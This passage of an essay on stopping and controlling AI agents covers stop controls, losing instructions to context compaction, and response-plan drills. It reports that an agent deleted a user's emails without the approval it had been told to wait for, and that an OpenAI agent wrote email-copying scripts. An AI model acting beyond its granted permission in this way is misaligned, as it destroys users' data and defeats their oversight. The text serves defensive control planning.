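The customer can be fast at every earlier stage and still be slow to stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to her main email inbox. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails without waiting. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she noticed while it was happening and tried to stop it from her phone, but couldn't and had to run to the computer.

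Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent almost immediately. The delay came from having the stop control on a different device. A provider can fix this by putting a stop button everywhere the user receives the agent's messages and making sure it works while the agent is busy.

The agent had also lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that this happened when her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens earlier conversation to fit the model's memory. The OpenAI agent also wrote its email-copying scripts after a context reset. Neither case proves that losing context was the whole cause, but a requirement for approval should be a rule in the harness, where compaction can't remove it.

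### A response plan

A company that uses agents can settle most of these questions before an incident. Its plan should list who is on duty at each hour, which alerts page them, and which processes they may stop without approval. It should also list the credentials each agent holds and how to revoke them, because looking this up during an incident adds delay. Finally, the plan should set a deadline for telling affected outsiders and name a person who can approve a restart.

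The company then has to test the plan with a harmless planted alert and measure the time until the last process has ended. On 20 September, measuring only until somebody acknowledged the alert would have given a response time of three minutes. Even if a company runs a drill every month for a year and the stop works all 12 times, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, which is practical only if software runs the test automatically, for example at the start of every long job. Automatic tests don't test how staff respond, so the company still needs occasional drills at night and at weekends.
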